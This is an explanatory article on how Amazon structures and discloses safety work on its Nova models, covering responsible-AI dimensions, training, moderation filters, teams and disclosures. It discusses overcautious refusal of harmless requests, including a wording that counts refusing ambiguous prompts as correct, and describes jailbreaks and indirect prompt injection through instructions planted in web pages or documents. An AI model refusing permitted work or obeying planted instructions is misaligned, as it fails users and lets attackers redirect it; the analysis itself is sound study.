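# How Amazon organizes and discloses safety work on its Nova models

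## The Nova models and the documents that describe them

Amazon Nova is a family of AI models that Amazon builds and has sold since December 2024 through its cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Some of the models answer questions, read documents and write code. Others make pictures or video, or hold spoken conversations. All of them are foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains on a broad range of data and that customers then use for many purposes the developer did not specify in advance.

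Businesses and software developers reach Nova mainly through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers Amazon's models alongside those of other companies, such as Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. A customer's product sends prompts to Bedrock and receives the model's answers, so the people using that product may not know that it relies on Nova. Anyone can also try the models for free at nova.amazon.com (Amazon, 2026). At the launch, Fortune (2024) reported that all of Amazon's internal teams could use Nova, including the team working on a new version of the Alexa voice assistant.

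Customers can train a Nova model further on their own data, or use a large one to teach a smaller one (distillation). With Nova Forge, a service that Amazon (2025) announced in December 2025, a company can mix in its own data at an early stage of training. These customizations complicate any account of safety, because Amazon tests the model it ships and a customer may run a somewhat different one. The *Responsible use* page in AWS's user guide calls safety "a shared responsibility between AWS and our customers".

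### The models, from 2024 to the wind-down

Amazon released the first five Nova models on 3 December 2024 and announced them in a notice that AWS News (2024) reposted as *Announcing Amazon Nova foundation models available today in Amazon Bedrock*. Nova Micro handles only text. Nova Lite and Nova Pro also accept images, documents and video, and reply in text. Nova Canvas generates images, and Nova Reel generated six-second videos at launch.

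Amazon added two models in 2025. Nova Sonic takes in speech and answers aloud. Nova Premier, released in April, was then the most capable Nova model. *Amazon Nova Premier* (Amazon, 2025) gives the model's capacity as one million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text), enough for a document of more than 400 pages or a 90-minute video. Premier was a short-lived product, but it is prominent in the safety record because Amazon devoted a separate evaluation report to its dangerous capabilities.

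The second generation, Nova 2, followed on 2 December 2025 with four models: Lite, Pro, Omni and Sonic. Omni reads and produces images, and the other three continue the earlier models of the same names. According to AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), Nova 2 Lite was immediately available to all customers, while Nova 2 Pro was available only in preview, a trial stage before general release.

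The Nova 2 models are much more capable than the first generation. The main change is that they can reason step by step before answering, and developers can set this reasoning to low, medium or high. In its Nova 2 technical report, Amazon reported that Premier got 17.3% right on AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, while the much cheaper Nova 2 Lite got 91.0%. A finding that Premier lacked some dangerous skill therefore can't be assumed to hold for its successors. Amazon also compared Nova 2 Pro with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reported that it matched or exceeded them across broad benchmarks. Since Amazon chose to compare its model's ability with these companies' models, it has little reason to object to a comparison of safety disclosures with the same companies.

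In late July 2026, Business Insider reported that Amazon was winding down much of the line. According to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026), employees described Premier, Nova 2 Omni, Canvas and Reel as in "keep the lights on" mode, meaning continued maintenance with less investment. Development reportedly continued on Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2 Sonic, Nova Forge and Nova Act, a service for automating work in a web browser. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) describes a shift of resources to a group called Frontier Model Research under Pieter Abbeel, who came to Amazon through its 2024 deal with the robotics startup Covariant. In MediaPost's *Amazon Phases Out Some AI Models, Advances Others* (2026), an Amazon spokesperson explained the changes by saying that the company's AI portfolios evolve with customer needs. The new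 group released its own model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026 (Amazon, 2026).

AWS had scheduled and begun the formal retirements well before the July reports. It first moves a model to "Legacy" status, which closes it to new customers, and at least six months later to "end of life", when requests to it fail. AWS's *Model lifecycle* page, as it stood in May 2026, shows that Premier and the first Sonic became Legacy on 13 March 2026, and Canvas and Reel on 30 March. The July reports added the internal decision about development and the reduced priority for Omni.

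By early November the first Sonic, Canvas and Reel had all reached end of life, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* page. That page has one table for models with a retirement date and another for models already retired. Micro, Lite, Pro, Nova 2 Lite and Nova 2 Sonic are in neither, so AWS still offered them and had announced no end date. The status of Nova 2 Pro and Nova 2 Omni is less clear. Neither is in the March 2026 catalogue of Amazon models on AWS's *Amazon* page for Bedrock, and as of July Amazon had given no end date for Omni. Both seem to be previews that never became ordinary products.

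Premier is also missing from the November tables, though AWS's *Nova Premier* product page gives 14 September 2026 as its last day. The page lists the launch date as 31 October 2025, six months after Amazon's technical report and AWS's *Amazon Nova Premier, our most capable model for complex tasks* (2025) presented the model. It also lists the end of life as "no sooner than" 31 October 2026, which contradicts the September date a few lines below. The technical reports and announcements are therefore a better guide to how long after a launch a safety result appeared.

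### Terms that recur in the safety documents

A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it will continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers shape its behaviour afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to imitate good responses to example requests, including refusals where appropriate.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the main model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Amazon, 2025) lists this method for the first Nova text models, along with direct preference optimization, a variant that learns from the pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Amazon's stated aim was to match human preferences "in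 both quality and responsibility". The same stage of training therefore shaped both helpfulness and safety, and raters who reward one too heavily can weaken the other.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. For tests where each answer is either right or wrong, Amazon computes a 95% margin of error as 1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/N), where S is the share of right answers and N is the number of questions. Premier's score of 57.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a margin of 6.9 points either way. Four times as many questions would halve that margin. In safety testing, whether a high score is good depends on what the test measures. Developers want a model to refuse a high share of dangerous requests, but a high score on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons is a warning sign.

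Red teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave so that its developer can find and fix weaknesses. Testers may be employees, outside specialists or software. Among other things, they look for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or disguising a request so that the model gives an answer its training or filters should have blocked. A familiar example is having a character in a story ask a forbidden question. A red team can change its approach after every refusal, unlike a benchmark, which uses questions written in advance.

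OpenAI and Anthropic report a model's safety test results and describe its safeguards in a document called a system card. Amazon has spread the same subjects over several documents with different purposes.

### Where Amazon writes about safety

| Document | Date | Purpose | What it holds on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report and model card | December 2024 (first five models); 30 April 2025 (Premier); December 2025 (Nova 2) | Presents new models, mostly through capability benchmarks | A section on responsible AI near the end |
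| AWS AI Service Card | In place for first-generation models by October 2025; Nova 2 Lite has one too | Informs customers about capabilities, limits and proper use | An overview of how Amazon tests the model |
| User-guide page on responsible use | No fixed date; separate pages for first-generation Nova and Nova 2 | Guides customers who build on the models | Eight headings for responsible AI, the content Amazon moderates, and checks that fall to the customer |
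| Frontier Model Safety Framework ("the Framework") | February 2025 | Sets company policy on severe risks | Capability thresholds, methods of evaluation and safeguards |
| Frontier evaluation report | 2025 (Premier) | Tests one model against the Framework | Assessments of weapons, cyberattack and AI-research capabilities |
| Hiroshima process report | 31 October 2025 | Answers a questionnaire from the OECD, an intergovernmental body | Short descriptions of practice, with references to the other documents |

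A customer looking for the "model card" of a Nova model could reasonably land on any of three kinds of document. In the AI field, the phrase usually means a short document on how a model performs, what it is for and where it fails. Amazon uses it in the titles of its technical reports. AWS also uses it for the product pages in the Bedrock manual, which give a model's launch date, input limits and server regions but almost nothing on safety. The Nova 2 Lite page directs readers to a "model/service card", which is the AI Service Card in the table.

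On the user-guide page, the most practical of the documents, AWS lists the kinds of content it tries to moderate, such as instructions for cybercrime, self-harm and child abuse, and warns that Nova "may produce inaccurate or inappropriate content". Customers who use the models for consequential decisions must assess the risks themselves and arrange human oversight. The page gives readers no way to check how often the moderation works.

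Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is part of a voluntary scheme that grew out of the G7 group of wealthy democracies. AI developers answer a common set of questions, and the OECD publishes the answers. Amazon's report concentrates on Nova and is useful for finding where Amazon covers a topic, since it answers many of the questions by naming a section of the Framework. It adds some detail on how prompts and answers pass through filters, but little evidence about how well the models behave. When asked about publishing the results of its evaluations, Amazon answered yes and gave the Premier evaluation report as its example.

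### Work, description and results

A company can do safety work, describe how it does that work, and publish the results. Readers can easily confuse these when a document covers all three in a few paragraphs.

The section on cyberattacks in the Premier technical report illustrates how Amazon discloses its safety work. Amazon says its own security experts red-teamed the model and ran uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. It also names four public benchmarks, three for knowledge of cybersecurity and one for tasks in a simulated environment. The only result it reports is that Premier stayed below the threshold at which the Framework would restrict its release. The section gives no benchmark scores and omits the number of people in the uplift studies, although the report gives margins of error for several of Premier's capability scores a few pages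 earlier.

Outsiders can't tell from that document how close Premier came to the threshold, but this doesn't mean that Amazon skipped the tests or that Premier did badly on them. The Nova 2 report is similar. Its responsible-AI section is about two and a half pages long and has one table of scores, which show how well the models classify other people's text as safe or unsafe. Amazon introduces that exercise as "not directly related to model safety".

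## The eight responsible-AI dimensions and how they enter training

Amazon sorts its responsible-AI aims into eight dimensions, which AWS also applies to its other AI services. Amazon made them the basis for Nova in the December 2024 technical report, which gives the definitions below. It trains five of the dimensions into the model's behaviour and pursues the other three through research, company procedures and information for outsiders.

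| Dimension | Amazon's definition | Where Amazon mainly applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | "Preventing harmful system output and misuse" | Model behaviour |
| Fairness | "Considering impacts on different groups of stakeholders" | Model behaviour |
| Veracity and robustness | "Achieving correct system outputs, even with unexpected or adversarial inputs" | Model behaviour |
| Controllability | "Having mechanisms to monitor and steer AI system behavior" | Model behaviour |
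| Privacy and security | "Appropriately obtaining, using, and protecting data and models" | Model behaviour and data handling |
| Explainability | "Understanding and evaluating system outputs" | Research and tools |
| Governance | "Incorporating best practices into the AI supply chain, including providers and deployers" | Company procedures |
| Transparency | "Enabling stakeholders to make informed choices about their engagement with an AI system" | Documents and labels |

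Most of these definitions describe an activity without requiring a particular result. A team could consider a model's impacts on different groups, find that it works badly for one of them, release it anyway, and still meet the fairness definition. Amazon Science's blog post *Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI*, published the day after the launch, sets a stricter standard for fairness that could be tested: "Results should be of consistent quality across different groups of stakeholders". The post's safety definition is weaker than the report's, because its goal is to deter harmful outputs and misuse rather than prevent them.

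### Headings that are easy to confuse

Safety concerns the harm a model's output could do, and controllability concerns whether people can observe the model and change what it does. A model could have either property without the other. It might never produce anything harmful but resist every attempt to correct it, or it might respond perfectly to steering but write malware on request.

AWS's service card *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* explains controllability through the two main ways the company can control the model, which are choosing the training data and filtering prompts and answers. In the December 2024 report, Amazon links controllability to a partnership with METR, a research organization that tests how much AI systems can do on their own.

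Veracity means that an answer is true. Robustness means that the answer stays right when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. To measure robustness, AWS makes small changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning, and counts the model as correct only if it answers every version correctly. In symbols, the score is

R = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ

where N is the number of original prompts and cᵢⱼ is 1 if the model gets version j of prompt i right and 0 if it doesn't. This is a demanding measure. A model that gets each version right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would score only 59% on prompts with five versions each (0.9⁵). A model that gives the same wrong answer to all five gets nothing for consistency, so the score combines truth with stability. AWS describes the method in the card but gives no score for Nova 2 Lite.

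Amazon also uses "robustness" to mean resistance to deliberate attack. The December 2024 report groups these attacks by aim: extracting sensitive data, making a connected system take an unauthorized action, degrading the service, or producing malicious content. A jailbreak that produces bomb-making instructions is therefore a failure of both robustness and safety.

Governance covers how companies conduct themselves, both Amazon as the provider and the customers who deploy its models, while transparency covers what other people can learn about the models and how they are managed. The two are separate, since a company can review its models strictly without publishing anything about the reviews, or fully disclose a careless process.

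### How the list grew from six to eight

When AWS introduced its AI Service Cards on 30 November 2022, it had a shorter list of six dimensions: fairness and bias, robustness, explainability, governance, transparency, and privacy and security (AWS, 2022). *Responsible AI in Practice* (Sephus, 2022), a set of slides with a 2022 AWS copyright, presents the same six as questions, some of them more pointed than today's definitions. For explainability, the question is whether the system offers "a clear rationale for its decisions", which is a property of the system, while the current definition, "understanding and evaluating system outputs", describes something people do.

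Safety, controllability and veracity came later, perhaps because of the kind of product AWS first documented. According to an AWS blog post (2022), the first three service cards covered face matching, reading identity documents and transcribing English speech. These systems can do harm, but they return only a match, a few fields or a transcript. A model that generates text can write instructions for making drugs or invent a court case.

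The date of the change is uncertain. *AWS Announces AI Service Cards* (2023), a post on AWS's community site, mentions veracity in November 2023, but one post is weak evidence of an official revision. All eight headings were in place by the time AWS (2024) announced the service cards for Nova. For these headings, Amazon's technical report cites an AWS web page that its staff consulted on 20 November 2024, about two weeks before the launch, so Amazon applied an existing company-wide list to Nova.

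The definition of governance also broadened. SiliconANGLE (2022) described it as how an organization defines and enforces responsible practices internally. The newer definition covers the whole supply chain, including customers who deploy a model, which matches AWS's position that customers are partly responsible for safety.

The eight headings have stayed the same since Nova's launch. The December 2025 card for Nova 2 Lite lists them with almost identical definitions, as does AWS's *Responsible AI* web page, where the company promises to "assess and update" the list as the technology changes.

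### From design objectives to a trained model

The December 2024 report gives Amazon's fullest account of how the dimensions shape a model. Staff first turned them into detailed design objectives, meant to guide decisions from data collection to the filters around the finished product. Staff drew on laws, voluntary frameworks and commitments to customers, and several groups inside Amazon reviewed the objectives. The report doesn't include any of the objectives, so a reader can't look up, say, how Amazon wants a model to respond to a question about poisons.

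The closest public text is a list of eleven kinds of content that AWS moderates, in the user guide for the first Nova generation. Some entries are specific, covering tobacco and alcohol as well as controlled substances, and allowing full nudity only in a scientific, educational or reference context. Most entries belong under safety or fairness. One deals with malware and another with certain kinds of misinformation, but none covers controllability or explainability. AWS says its guidelines go beyond the list.

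After setting its objectives, Amazon selected the pre-training data, the large body of material a model first learns from. It removed or de-identified some types of personal information "when feasible". The report doesn't give figures for how much Amazon removed or describe any filtering of dangerous technical material.

For supervised fine-tuning, Amazon created single-turn and multi-turn example conversations in several languages that demonstrate responsible answers. The multi-turn examples are useful because a user can approach a forbidden subject gradually, through messages that each look innocent. Amazon then ran "helpfulness/harmfulness studies" to decide on the mix of fine-tuning data. A model trained on too few safety examples goes along with dangerous requests, but too many make it refuse harmless ones. Amazon did not publish the mix or the results of the studies.

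During reinforcement learning, Amazon used a separate reward model for responsible AI as well as people's general preferences between answers. According to Amazon Science, the company's own annotators labelled the data for this reward model, which covered all eight dimensions.

How Amazon combined the two kinds of reward is not public. A simple way to do it would be a weighted sum:

r = r_pref + λ × r_RAI

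Here r_pref is the score for general preference, r_RAI is the score for responsibility, and λ sets how much responsibility counts. Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. In this invented example, a full answer scores 0.9 on preference and 0.3 on responsibility, while a refusal scores 0.2 and 0.8. Training favours the answer if 0.9 + 0.3λ is greater than 0.2 + 0.8λ, or when λ is below 1.4. Above 1.4, training with the same two reward models pushes Nova towards refusing. Any scheme that combines separate rewards involves a choice of this kind, and the eight definitions don't indicate how to make it.

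When testing or red teaming reveals a weakness, Amazon collects examples with a similar meaning and adds them to the next rounds of training.

Some dimensions don't fit neatly into the table's division between model behaviour and everything else. Privacy and security includes access controls on training data and on the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which fine-tuning can't provide. Conversely, Amazon didn't count transparency as governing behaviour in its first report, but lists it among the dimensions that its internal benchmarks for Premier and Nova 2 tested. A transparency benchmark might check whether a model discloses that it is an AI, but Amazon doesn't explain what it measured.

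### How Amazon turns a dimension into a test

Amazon keeps most of its responsible-AI tests private. Amazon Science describes an internal benchmark for each dimension and says staff keep adding examples from past red teaming. This makes it harder to tune a model to the benchmark and easier to notice when an old weakness returns. Amazon has also published its own benchmarks for three of the eight dimensions.

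The public ones help show how Amazon interprets its headings. For fairness, it built BOLD, a set of more than 23,000 unfinished sentences about people of different professions, genders, races, religions and political views. A model completes each sentence, and the test measures how toxic the result is. This catches insults, but a model that is always polite could still serve some groups worse. Another Amazon project, Multi-VALUE, addresses part of this gap by rewriting standard American English into 50 dialects so that testers can see whether a model's performance drops.

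For veracity and robustness, the INVITE method generates questions with a false premise, such as one that asks which part of Canada contains a village that is actually in Poland. For privacy and security, LLM-PIEval hides instructions in documents that a model consults while answering an ordinary question. These instructions are meant to make the model misuse a sensitive function, such as a bank connection.

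The December 2024 report lists BOLD and two outside benchmarks, RealToxicityPrompts and MM-SafetyBench, among those Amazon used on the first Nova models, but gives no scores for them.

### Moderation while the model is in use

Training doesn't prevent every harmful response or misuse, so Amazon places separate moderation models before and after the main one. The input model looks for malicious or illegal material and for attempts to get around the main model's training. The output model checks the answer. Amazon says these filters also let it respond more quickly to new threats, presumably because it can update a filter without retraining Nova.

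According to the Nova 2 Lite card, the service filters the prompt, adds any material the customer has asked for, generates an answer, filters the answer and returns it. The added material can include web pages, which arrive after the prompt has been filtered. An attacker could plant instructions on a page for the model to follow, which is known as indirect prompt injection. AWS says its web-search feature has runtime filtering against this. The Hiroshima report describes the same processing sequence for Micro, Lite, Pro and Premier.

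Using three barriers in a row (input filter, trained model, output filter) blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. If each barrier missed 10% of harmful requests, and their errors were independent, only 0.1% would get past all three. If each wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests, about 3% would be blocked overall. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a disguised request that gets past the input filter may well get past the main model too. The real protection is therefore probably weaker than this calculation suggests.

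Nova 2 Lite supports more than 200 languages, but AWS intends the guardrails for only the 15 in which it optimized the model. Those 15 don't include Bengali or Indonesian, each of which has well over 100 million speakers. AWS tells customers who work in languages outside the 15 to check the model's answers carefully.

### When the dimensions conflict

Amazon's definition of safety covers misuse, which can be hard to identify from a prompt alone. A chemist trying to prevent an accident and someone who wants to make a toxic gas can use exactly the same words to ask which reagents produce it when mixed, and the model can't reliably distinguish between them. AWS's examples of prompts that Nova 2 Lite won't answer, which ask how to make a bomb, produce meth or harm animals, are much easier to judge.

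In the same card, AWS applies a different standard to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It compares the model with internet searches, scientific articles and paid experts, and reports no indication that Nova 2 Lite increases access to information about such threats. By that standard, the chemist should get an answer, since any safety manual contains it, but a filter triggered by the topic might block it. AWS can hold both standards because it uses the comparison to judge the model as a whole and the filters to judge single prompts, but only the filters affect whether the chemist gets an answer.

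The eight dimensions don't include helpfulness, so they have no obvious place for false refusals, where a model refuses a harmless request. A model that refused everything would produce no harmful output, insults or false statements. Amazon clearly knows this, because an Amazon Science post describes separate test sets for false refusals, which are larger than the safety sets and designed to resemble ordinary use. The post doesn't give a false-refusal rate. In the user guide, AWS advises customers whose prompts run into moderation to compare them with its content guidelines and reword them, which leaves customers to fix mistaken refusals themselves.

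Amazon's comparisons of image models exclude refusals. If a prompt triggered a filter in either Nova Canvas or the competing model, Amazon discarded it before human raters saw any images. It did the same a year later for Nova 2 Omni. A model could therefore refuse a large share of harmless prompts without lowering its ratings.

A true answer can also help an attacker. For example, people repairing a known software flaw and people exploiting it might both ask how it works. Veracity and safety conflict less here than they seem to, because a refusal isn't a falsehood and the veracity definition doesn't require a model to answer. But a refusal leaves the defender without help. AWS's content list includes "any content that facilitates cyber-crime", which, read literally, would cover a good deal of ordinary security work.

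The definitions don't rank the dimensions. AWS was aware of trade-offs by 2022, when one of Sephus's slides had the heading "Tradeoffs in responsible AI". For Nova, the balance among the dimensions depends on the mix of training examples, the weight on each reward and the sensitivity of the filters. Filtering favors caution, because a filter can block an answer but can't make the model provide one.

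The definitions also don't include a passing score. In the Nova 2 Lite card, AWS reports that the model responded safely to 95.8% of 1,400 prompts designed to elicit biased content, which means it failed on about 60. The card gives no target for that figure, and customers have to decide whether their own test results are good enough. The release thresholds in Amazon's Framework cover only weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, so a model could do badly on fairness without approaching any of them.

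### Settings that relax moderation

AWS partly addresses the problem of the chemist by vetting customers in advance. *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025), an AWS notice dated 21 October, announced that organizations with an approved business need could loosen the moderation of Nova Lite and Nova Pro. Organizations apply through their AWS account manager. The notice doesn't give the criteria for approval or the number of customers approved.

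The settings cover four areas:

- **Safety:** dangerous activities, weapons and controlled substances
- **Sensitive content:** profanity, nudity and bullying
- **Fairness:** bias and culture
- **Security:** malware and malicious content

These don't match the eight dimensions. "Sensitive content" isn't one of them, and safety has a narrower meaning here than in Amazon's general definition.

According to AWS's documentation, *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings*, customers can relax controls on security alone, on the other three areas together, or on all four. The first option suits a security company that needs to analyse malware. Customers can't adjust the other three areas separately, so a publisher of crime novels that wants profanity also has to accept looser controls on weapons and bias. Protections for children and for privacy stay in place under every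 setting.

The documentation lists two main controls on Nova's output, the training of the core model and the output filter, but doesn't specify which of them a setting changes. Customers get access the same way they would deploy a custom model, which suggests that they may receive a differently trained version of Nova and not just a weaker filter. If so, safety results for the standard model would be little evidence of how safe their version is.

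Ordinary fine-tuning raises a similar problem. In the Nova 2 Lite card, AWS says it uses an adaptation method that minimizes changes to the model's built-in protections, and it tells customers to test the result. The card doesn't compare refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, which would show how well the method works.

### What Amazon means by explainability and transparency

Of the eight dimensions, Amazon discloses the least about explainability. In the December 2024 report, it says it used "various explainable AI methods" during development to guide decisions about training and safeguards, but it doesn't name any of the methods or give an example of a decision they changed. It refers customers to SageMaker Clarify, an AWS tool for explaining a model's predictions.

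The Nova 2 Lite card is more concrete. It suggests that customers use chain-of-thought techniques, in which the model writes out its steps, to understand how it reached a conclusion. To find out where a piece of information came from, they can connect the model to a collection of documents. The second suggestion is sound within limits, since a person can open the cited document and check.

The first is more doubtful. Nova 2 Lite has a reasoning mode, but customers who turn it on see the word "REDACTED" where the reasoning would be, and they pay for the hidden text as output. They can still ask for an explanation in the answer, but a model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached the answer, and customers have no reasoning text to compare it with. AWS acknowledges this limitation in the card and advises customers who need to see the reasoning for debugging or auditing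 to take it into account.

Amazon defines "transparency" as enabling stakeholders to make informed choices about their dealings with an AI system. People in AI policy often use the word for publishing test results and other evidence about a model, but a company can meet Amazon's definition in several ways without releasing any safety scores. In the first technical report, the paragraph on transparency covers only the marking of AI-generated images and video. Amazon's Hiroshima report adds service cards, technical reports and a website.

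The definition arguably demands more than this, since a bank choosing between two models can hardly make an informed choice about safety if neither developer has published comparable results. But "stakeholders" can also mean paying customers, whom Amazon can inform without informing everyone. In the Hiroshima report, Amazon says it gives enterprise customers more detailed information about its risk management through direct communication. That is compatible with the definition, but it means that researchers, journalists and the people who use a customer's product have to rely on the public documents.

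### Amazon's responsible-AI sections compared

Amazon kept the same eight dimensions in its later technical reports but wrote much less about them.

| Report | Length of section | What is new | Numbers on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Nova models, December 2024 | About four pages | Definitions, training steps, moderation, and measures for particular dimensions | Counts of attack techniques and test prompts, but no scores for the models |
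| Nova Premier, April 2025 | Under two pages | The Framework and its three areas of severe risk | No scores |
| Nova 2, December 2025 | About two and a half pages | Tests with reasoning on and off, and scores for recognizing unsafe text | Scores for moderating other people's text only |

Amazon presents the Premier report as an addendum to the first one, which accounts for some of the difference in length. Amazon describes its approach as similar and refers readers to the first report for details. The Premier report omits the table of definitions, the responsible-AI reward model, and the paragraphs on governance, explainability and transparency. Amazon says it updated its design objectives after feedback from experts, but doesn't identify the changes. The report contains a fair amount about weapons and cyberattacks and almost nothing about fairness.

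Nova Sonic, the speech model, came out a few weeks before Premier and has its own technical report. The report describes the model as a single system that processes speech and text and adapts its voice to the speaker's tone. This complicates moderation, because a sentence that is harmless in writing can be threatening when spoken. AWS's launch notice, *Announcing Amazon Nova Sonic, a new speech-to-speech model* (2025), lists content moderation and watermarking as built-in protections.

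In its Premier report, Amazon says that its evaluations ensure "consistent rejection of unsafe or ambiguous prompts", but in its Nova 2 report it mentions only unsafe prompts. Taken literally, the Premier wording counts a refusal as correct whenever a request could have either a good or a bad purpose, which would include the chemist's question. The later wording is more reasonable. Amazon may have changed its policy between the two models, or someone may just have edited the sentence. Published false-refusal rates for each model would help show which happened.

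The Nova 2 report also mentions two new safety tests that Amazon built with partners. D-REX tests for dangerous reasoning, and QRLLM estimates the risk of catastrophic answers over a long conversation. Both are relevant to a model that reasons before it answers. Amazon says its evaluations show "strong performance" but gives no results for either test.

For the content-moderation scores, the only ones in the Nova 2 section, Amazon uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe texts that the model flags):

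F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, so it can't get a high F1 score on a balanced test. This makes F1 a reasonable check on overcautious labelling, but a model that correctly flags a request may still answer it.

| Model | Aegis | WildGuard | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | 77.1 | 76.0 | 50.4 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 85.8 | 84.7 | 56.5 |
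| Nova Pro | 84.4 | 75.3 | 45.8 |
| Nova 2 Pro | 81.4 | 84.9 | 54.7 |

Amazon reports "significant jumps" over the first generation, and the newer model scored higher in five of these six comparisons. In the sixth, Nova 2 Pro scored three points lower on Aegis than the model it replaced, and Amazon doesn't comment on the drop.

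## Who does safety work on Nova

Five groups at Amazon share the work of making Nova safe before release. Its safety documents give no headcount or budget for any of them, and very little information about who reports to whom.

| Group | Safety work | What is public about its size and place |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) | Builds the Nova models and signs the technical reports | Its head reports to Amazon's chief executive |
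| Amazon Nova Responsible AI | Tests models against the Framework and signs the evaluation reports | Seven authors on one report, eight on the next |
| Data annotators, analysts and subject experts | Write test prompts and attack the models | Nothing |
| Internal cybersecurity teams | Test whether a model helps with cyberattacks | Nothing |
| Responsible AI Governance | Coordinates requirements for AI products across the company | A central team that works with others across Amazon |

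Amazon's Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) department trains Nova. In the technical reports, the department describes the responsible-AI training as its own work.

The group that tests Nova for severe risks has published at least two papers. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, found Premier below the Framework's thresholds. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, reached the same conclusion about Nova 2 Lite. The papers name ten people in total, five of whom appear on both. The group could be much larger, since the papers may not name everyone in it.

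In its first technical report, Amazon describes an internal data annotation team that wrote test examples for each of the eight responsible-AI dimensions. Specialists in areas such as security and controllability added hostile prompts. Trained data analysts and subject experts also attacked the models regularly, and Amazon used the failure patterns they found to guide the next stage of development.

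If the people who wrote these tests also labelled the data for the responsible-AI reward model, any mistake they made about what counts as a good answer could end up in both the training and the tests, and the model would score well for repeating it. Amazon doesn't say whether different people did the two jobs.

Amazon's internal cybersecurity teams tried to get Nova Premier to write malware that security software would miss and to find serious flaws in open-source code. The same teams judged the results. Outside organizations reviewed the results on weapons and AI research, but Krishna and colleagues name no outside reviewer for cyberattacks.

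The governance team has the broadest role. According to Amazon's Hiroshima report, it works with responsible-AI teams around the company, which write requirements for the staff who build AI products. These teams assess the builders' progress "as implementation continues to advance", which suggests that Amazon was still introducing the checks in late 2025. The Framework places Amazon's rules on severe risks within the same governance program, to give the whole company "visibility" into whether teams follow them. It leaves the decision to release a model with senior leadership, not with the governance program.

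Once a model is in use, AWS's Trust & Safety and Fraud teams look for abuse on the company's cloud. They probably see little of what people do with Nova, because Amazon says Bedrock doesn't store or review customers' prompts or the model's answers. This protects customers' privacy, but it leaves much of the misuse for automated filters to spot.

### How responsible AI enters product planning

Amazon plans many of its products by "working backwards". Before deciding what to build, a team describes what the customer should get, typically by drafting a press release and a list of likely questions.

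Amazon says it starts responsible-AI work on Nova at the design phase. Specialists in responsible-AI science and data advise on the design and later assess what the developers have built. The process also includes routine testing, reviews with customers and staff training. Under the Framework, Amazon also tests for severe risks during training and before release, and repeats these tests before any update that could make a model meaningfully more capable.

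Early involvement can help safety staff influence choices that are hard to reverse, such as what data a model learns from. But a method that starts from the customer will tend to favour the customer's worries. A bank will ask for a model that doesn't insult its clients or leak their data. It is much less likely to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a chemical weapon, so someone on the product team has to raise that. Amazon describes "consultations" and "assessments" by its specialists but doesn't say whether a specialist who objects can delay a model.

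### Research that Amazon counts as safety work

In the Framework, Amazon gives two examples of its investments in advanced safety research: the AGI SF Lab in San Francisco and the Trusted AI Challenge, a competition for university teams.

The lab is a doubtful example of safety work. When Amazon announced it, the initial focus was "new foundational capabilities" for AI agents, which are systems that take actions on a computer or in the physical world. Amazon may have meant to include research on making agents safer, but the announced goal was to make AI more capable. The lab has since closed. The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* dates the lab to 2024, after Amazon's deal with the startup Adept, and lists its closure among the events that preceded the Nova cutbacks.

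The challenge fits the label better, as do some of the university centers. Amazon funds a center on secure and trusted machine learning at the University of Southern California and a research hub at MIT, and says it works with academics there on the risks of frontier AI and ways to reduce them.

The Hiroshima report does contain some budget figures, all for research outside the company:

- With the US National Science Foundation, Amazon jointly funded a $20 million, three-year program on fairness in AI, which supported 70 faculty members and produced 283 publications.
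- It committed $5 million in computing credits to a US government consortium on AI safety.
- It committed £5 million to an alignment research project led by the UK AI Security Institute.
- It put about $1 million into a fairness track within its research awards.

Amazon also has fourteen university hubs, which have funded more than 120 research projects and 65 PhD fellowships since 2021. It doesn't say how many of these concern safety.

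None of this is a good measure of the safety work on Nova. The $20 million includes the government's share, and academics who study fairness don't decide how Amazon trains a model. Their findings help only if Amazon's staff have the time and authority to apply them, and Amazon gives no figures for those staff.

### New leaders and a new research group

Rohit Prasad, the former head scientist for the Alexa voice assistant, ran the AGI department while it built the first two generations of Nova. According to Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025), almost all of the effort's early leaders were former Alexa executives.

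In December 2025, about two weeks after the Nova 2 launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, announced in a public memo that Prasad was leaving. Peter DeSantis, who reports directly to Jassy, took over a new organization that combines AGI with chip design and quantum computing. DeSantis had been at Amazon for more than 27 years, most recently running AWS's computing, storage and database services.

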